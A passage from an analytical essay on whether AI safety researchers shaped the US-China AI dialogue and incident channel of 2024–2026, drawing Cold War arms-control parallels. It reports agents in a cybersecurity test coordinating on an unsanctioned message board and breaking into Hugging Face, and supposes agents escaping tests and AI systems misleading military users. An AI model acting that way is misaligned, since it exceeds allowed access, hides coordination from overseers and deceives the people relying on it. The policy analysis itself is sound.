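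Talks would also let each side see how seriously the other takes a danger. After several hours of detailed questions, officials can tell whether their counterparts have thought about the problem, even if they do not believe the other side's promises. Sheehan describes the result as confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from trust in its intentions. This confidence could correct the assumption that a silent rival has abandoned safety altogether, but it would not show that the rival's leaders will follow their experts.

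Sheehan firmly opposes loosening controls on advanced chips in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that acts only as a concession will do the work badly. If looser controls are all Chinese officials want, he would walk away. This conflicts to some extent with Xiao's request for restraint on sanctions, although she asks for it around the time of meetings and does not make it a condition of safety work. Gorbachev faced a similar choice over Star Wars, and got his first missile treaty after he stopped making missile cuts conditional on limits to that program.

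The proposal requires much less than a transnational epistemic community. Each country needs experts whom its own government believes. This is closer to Adler's account of the arms controllers than to Evangelista's. Differences over definitions and doubts about the independence of foreign scientists matter less when no agreement is being signed.

Safety in parallel works best for measures that are worth taking alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 1 point of competitive advantage by running a safety test but reduces its expected losses from accidents by 2 points. It should run the test even if its rival does not. A six-month pause might reduce expected accident losses by 5 points, but the country would lose 10 points of advantage if its rival carried on. Neither country would pause alone, though both would gain if they paused together and kept their relative positions.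 They would need an agreement to do so and some way to verify compliance. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.

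## Have the researchers' ideas reached the two governments?

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in May 2024. They now talk about testing powerful models before release, warning each other of serious incidents and keeping AI under human control. Safety researchers had already recommended all three, but no published document shows an official taking one of these ideas from them. The case for the researchers' influence therefore depends on dates, wording and who had access to whom.

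### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Diplomats and White House staff ran the first official talks, in Geneva. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania to lead, rather than its arms control department. The science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator supported it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Geopolitechs' interpretation, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

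The two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the American attempt "shambolic" in a Brookings conversation with R. David Edelman. By then the Brookings group had been meeting its Chinese counterparts for more than four years, and its members could have told officials a good deal about what the other side would want to discuss. Either the officials did not ask, or the advice did not help enough, which is a problem for the view that unofficial talks prepare the way for official ones. Asia Society also found technical expertise "sorely lacking" in Geneva, and the channel ended when the American administration changed.

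In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). That statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when Asia Society wrote its briefing in mid-2026.

AI safety scientists probably had little influence on it. None of the five red lines that IDAIS had published eight months earlier concerns who decides to launch a nuclear weapon. Both governments had also addressed the subject before IDAIS first met in October 2023. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear strategy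 may well have influenced those documents, and the Brookings group has discussed AI and national security since 2019.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

The two governments held no further official talks on AI for two years. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to resume them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the US government at first issued no matching statement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

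Some former American officials supported the talks for reasons that had little to do with shared understanding. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché in Beijing, said talking would show Washington how China was developing AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking how else the United States could understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Paul Nitze suspected the Soviets of a similar motive when they agreed to inspections in the 1980s.

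In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

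Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line. Hours later, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They do not limit anyone's AI or let either government verify what the other is doing.

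The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical but used different names for the technology. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), yet Chinese officials went on writing "AI". American officials have adopted one of the researchers' most important words but not its meaning. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so they would say that no "SI incident" has ever happened, while the White House could use the phrase for an incident involving any current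 AI model.

It is unclear whether the two governments have held a first session of the new dialogue. The New York meeting counts as one if the Chinese commerce ministry's description is right. In their September texts, the governments then promised another exchange, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. When a reporter asked for a date in October, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The two leaders met there on 19 November and discussed AI, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

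### Matching expert texts with official ones

Several official statements of 2026 come close to what researchers had already written.

| Idea | Earlier expert text | Later official text | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | IDAIS statements from Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026) | Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Same subject, but the Shanghai scientists wanted compulsory tests and Bessent offered to exchange methods |
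| Warning each other of danger | IDAIS statements from Venice (September 2024) and London; Xiao's article, September 2026 | American and Chinese announcements, September 2026 | Close |
| Keeping AI under human control | IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | Xi's remarks, September and November 2026 | Same aim, without the specific limits |
| No unapproved self-copying or self-improvement | IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | None published | No match |
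| Human decisions on nuclear weapons | Not among the red lines | Lima statement, November 2024 | No match |

Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles the exchanges in Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel. But American officials did not need a dialogue with Chinese scientists to learn about such tests, because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, had been testing AI models since April 2024.

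The proposed incident channel is the closest match to the researchers' ideas. In Venice the scientists asked for agreements on how to handle emergencies, and in London they asked for shared warnings. On 3 September 2026 Xiao published her proposal for named emergency contacts. Less than three weeks later, American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents.

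The closeness of those last dates is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had already relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning the meeting, so work on the American proposal may have begun before Xiao's article appeared. Experts close to a government may also recommend what they know it is considering, much as scientists do in Chen's model. The Venice statement is better evidence because it came two years earlier, when the two governments had no such plan, but its signatories were not the first to think that rivals should be able to warn each other quickly.

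Bessent gave a different reason for the channel. He said that, "just like with any cross-border activity", the two leading AI powers should move from opacity to more transparency. A finance minister might talk about banks in the same way. He may have absorbed the safety researchers' argument and put it in familiar terms, or he may have reached the same conclusion from his own experience.

The governments have so far chosen the ideas that restrict companies least. Exchanging testing methods does not delay a product, and a warning channel does not prevent a company from building anything. The red lines on self-improvement and deception could delay some products and prevent others, and neither government has adopted them in its talks with the other. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules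 that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Adler and Haas found that politicians usually select experts' more moderate proposals, so one would expect this pattern if the researchers had some influence, but also if they had none and the governments did what was easy.

### Brookings's claim to have prepared the ground

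Brookings has made the most direct claim of influence. It called one account of its dialogue with Tsinghua "Laying the groundwork", and it says participants explored issues before the governments had fully developed their positions. Edelman is more modest: he does not think unofficial talks can ever have better access than official ones, but he hopes they contribute better ideas than officials would otherwise have.

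The dates and the participants' careers both support the claim. Edelman and Hass both worked in the White House, and Hass largely ran Xi's previous state visit to Washington, so they know which officials to call. The subjects overlap too. Both teams have discussed terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Xiao and her colleagues at CISS, her centre at Tsinghua, worry that accidents could be misread, particularly AI-enabled cyber incidents. Bessent likewise said the official dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

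None of this shows that the dialogue changed what either government did. Fear of misunderstanding already appears in China's 2021 position paper, so officials in Beijing did not need a joint glossary to learn of it. In the summer of 2026 Hass advised the two governments to align their agendas before they met, and in September Bessent and He discussed AI before their leaders did. But any diplomat who remembered Geneva would have given the same advice. Hass himself expected some progress because Trump and Xi had announced the talks knowing they would meet again in September.

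More convincing evidence would be a statement from an official crediting the dialogue, or a memo containing its ideas that was written before the government had settled its position. Such evidence may be hard to find even if Brookings is right, because an official who uses the "total deniability" that Edelman values will not tell historians where an idea came from.

Contact between experts and officials is easier to document. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), which organises the unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. In October 2025, participants in that dialogue had discussed proposals for more communication between the two governments (NCUSCR, 2026). Experts have also kept offering advice since the official dialogue began. At a Brookings event in October 2026, they discussed practical ways to run it, according to China Daily's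 *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts may have most to offer on these practical questions, because the governments have agreed to a dialogue and a channel but published few details of either.

### Did events persuade the governments instead?

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Chow reports that it increased concern at high levels in both countries. The following month Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, which the Trump administration had not done in its first sixteen months. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up a classified process for testing the most advanced models, mainly for their cyber abilities. The scientists' red lines covered five dangers, and Washington acted on the one that Mythos had just demonstrated. This is good evidence that the model influenced the American government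 more than the scientists' statements did.

The release of Mythos explains why the talks resumed in 2026 better than it explains why anyone thought of holding them, since Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva two years before the release.

The second event came in July, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the American evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in came after the May summit, so it did not cause the decision to talk. It may have helped produce the incident channel two months later by giving officials a concrete example of an event they might need to explain to each other. In her September article, Xiao cited the growing number of incidents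 to argue for cooperation.

Haas argued that shocks make officials look for experts, so he would not treat such events as an alternative to expert influence. The experts' influence depends on whom the officials consulted afterwards. After Sputnik, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House. There is no public sign that either government gave the scientists in IDAIS a comparable role after Mythos, although officials may have consulted some of them privately.

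The Cuban missile crisis made the need for a hotline obvious to both leaders. Washington and Beijing faced no such crisis in July 2026, though one company's agents had attacked another company. The case for a channel between the two governments depended on the argument that the next incident might cross a border and look like an attack. CISS and other participants in the dialogues were making that argument, so experts had more room to influence the decision than they did after Cuba.

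On the other hand, Schelling and his colleagues had a detailed proposal ready before the crisis, and the 1963 agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cable, details that the 2026 announcements lacked. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these points in private. If not, they have adopted the general idea of a hotline, familiar since 1963, without the technical advice that AI experts could add.

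They will need that advice, because this channel will be harder to make useful than the original hotline was. Khrushchev knew what he wanted to tell Kennedy, but an American president may not know that a company has lost control of its agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies notice 80 percent of serious incidents and report 75 percent of those to their government, which passes on half of those reports. Even with a perfect line between the capitals, the rival would learn of only 30 percent of serious incidents. Better monitoring inside companies and clear rules on what they must report would raise that figure, and safety researchers know much more about those subjects than diplomats do.

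### Where expert advice enters each government

Asia Society argues that neither government is well organised to use such advice. It finds that Xiao's "expertise-authority gap" also exists inside each government, because the officials who know how to test advanced models usually lack authority over them. Specialists in the two countries therefore agree on at least this problem with their governments.

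In Washington, most of the government's knowledge of AI testing is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot block a model's release. Collin Burns became its head in April 2026, but the White House forced him out after four days because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the new executive order into effect.

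Burns's removal is the clearest sign of how weak the researchers' position is. The arms controllers gained influence partly because Kennedy gave them jobs and kept them on. Burns, who had worked for the company that built Mythos, lost his post in the same month that Mythos alarmed Washington. The alarm evidently did not make the White House more willing to overlook his former employer.

Researchers can also reach the American government through the Energy Department. Its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models in top-secret conditions to see whether the models could help someone obtain nuclear or radiological weapons. The agency and the company also developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and have been sharing the method with other developers. This is the nearest American equivalent to Cold War scientists advising the government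 from inside its weapons programmes. Asia Society thinks these weapons may be the easiest subject for technical exchanges with China, because neither government wants others to acquire them.

The White House's cyber office and the intelligence agencies have more authority than CAISI but a narrower interest in the subject. The cyber office played a large part in drafting the June order, which encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. An expert on deceptive AI would find it harder to get a hearing there than an expert on hacking.

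China has at least as many agencies involved. Asia Society lists the internet regulator, the ministries responsible for industry, science, foreign affairs and security, and the armed forces, among others. It finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The safety researchers' most visible link to the government is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which employs two of the IDAIS signatories and advises the industry ministry.

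But He Lifeng leads the Chinese side of the new talks through the trade consultations, and no public record shows which AI experts advise him. If He Lifeng or Xi has a scientific adviser with the kind of access Velikhov had to Gorbachev, foreigners do not know who it is.

Asia Society expected each government's choice of who would run the dialogue to show how it thought about the problem. Both chose their trade negotiators. This helps in some ways, since Bessent is close to Trump and can get a decision quickly. But the Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI, so a warning from an American laboratory may have to pass through several agencies before it reaches him. The arrangement also ties AI safety to the dispute over advanced chips, and Kimmel wanted to keep the two separate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's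 access to chips. The leaders discussed AI safety anyway, so the dispute has not so far prevented talks on the subject.

### Human control of what?

The experts closest to the official talks expected them to begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals. Asia Society predicted an agenda of cybersecurity and biological misuse "at a minimum", with loss of control and self-improving AI only as possible topics "in the most optimistic scenario". The published record mostly matches these predictions. In September the Chinese account of the summit included a call for both countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

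That account also stated that "AI must be kept under human control". Xi repeated the point in Shenzhen, urging the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Researchers who signed the red lines could reasonably welcome this. But "human control" can mean that people should not hand certain decisions to a machine, which is how the Lima statement uses it, or that a machine should never be able to escape the people who run it, which is the IDAIS scientists' greater worry.

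Speaking about Shenzhen, Bessent told an interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation". An AI system that chose a single target for a drone would fall under the first description but probably not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting, which Xiong edited, does not mention the military commitment.

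Even the broader version would not address the scientists' central fear. An officer may approve every strike that an AI system recommends and still rely on the system for information about the target. If the system has learned to mislead its users, the officer does not really control the decision. The red line on deception was meant for such cases.

Loss of control could still enter the official talks through the incident channel, even if neither government puts it on the agenda. If another company's agents escape from a test and damage computers abroad, officials will have to decide whether to report it and how to describe it. To do that, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which Chinese and American specialists have so far defined differently. Those specialists could help by working on a shared definition before the first alert, just as Schelling did his work before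 the Cuban crisis.
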